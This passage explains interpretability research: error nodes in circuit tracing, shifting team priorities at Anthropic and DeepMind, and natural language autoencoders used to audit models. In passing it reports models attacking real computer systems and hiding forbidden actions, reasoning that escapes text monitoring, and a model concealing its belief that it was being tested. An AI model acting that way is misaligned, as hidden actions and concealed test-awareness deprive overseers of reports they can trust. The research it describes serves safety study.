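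With 10 million features, 61 percent of the influence from the prompt to the answer followed paths that avoided error nodes, and the other 39 percent passed through at least one. With separate transcoders for each layer and the same total number of features, only 37 percent avoided error nodes.

Much of this improvement comes from shorter paths. Shi and colleagues report that the average path fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3, while the share of each node's input that came from interpretable sources rose only from 78 to 80 percent. If every step avoids error nodes at those rates, the expected share of error-free influence rises from 40 percent (0.78^3.7) to 60 percent (0.80^2.3), close to the measured values. Even a small error at each step can therefore leave much of a long explanation incomplete.

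*What is the functional role of SAE errors* argues that error nodes matter most on complex, rare or unfamiliar prompts, which are often what researchers most want to understand. Deleting the error nodes is not a solution, since doing so in the residual stream severely disrupted the model's behavior in another study of circuits.

Anthropic also applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because this is a share of prompts, it doesn't show how much of the model's activity is explained. It also doesn't show that the method works worse on larger models, since the 61 percent for the smaller model measures influence within graphs.

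### Anthropic's shift away from complete explanation

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now focuses more on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on more general descriptions of how models think.

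Lindsey mainly attributes the change to urgent practical needs, though a complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, so monitoring its text may catch less. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. The change doesn't show whether the part that dictionaries leave out can be reduced further.

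Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Joshua Engels, Lewis Smith and colleagues described moving from ambitious reverse engineering toward solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

One alternative to a dictionary is to translate activations directly into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

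This approach can still leave things out, even though it has no fixed list of features and no width to choose. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require faithful descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods. Anthropic now uses such tools in monitoring its models, but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
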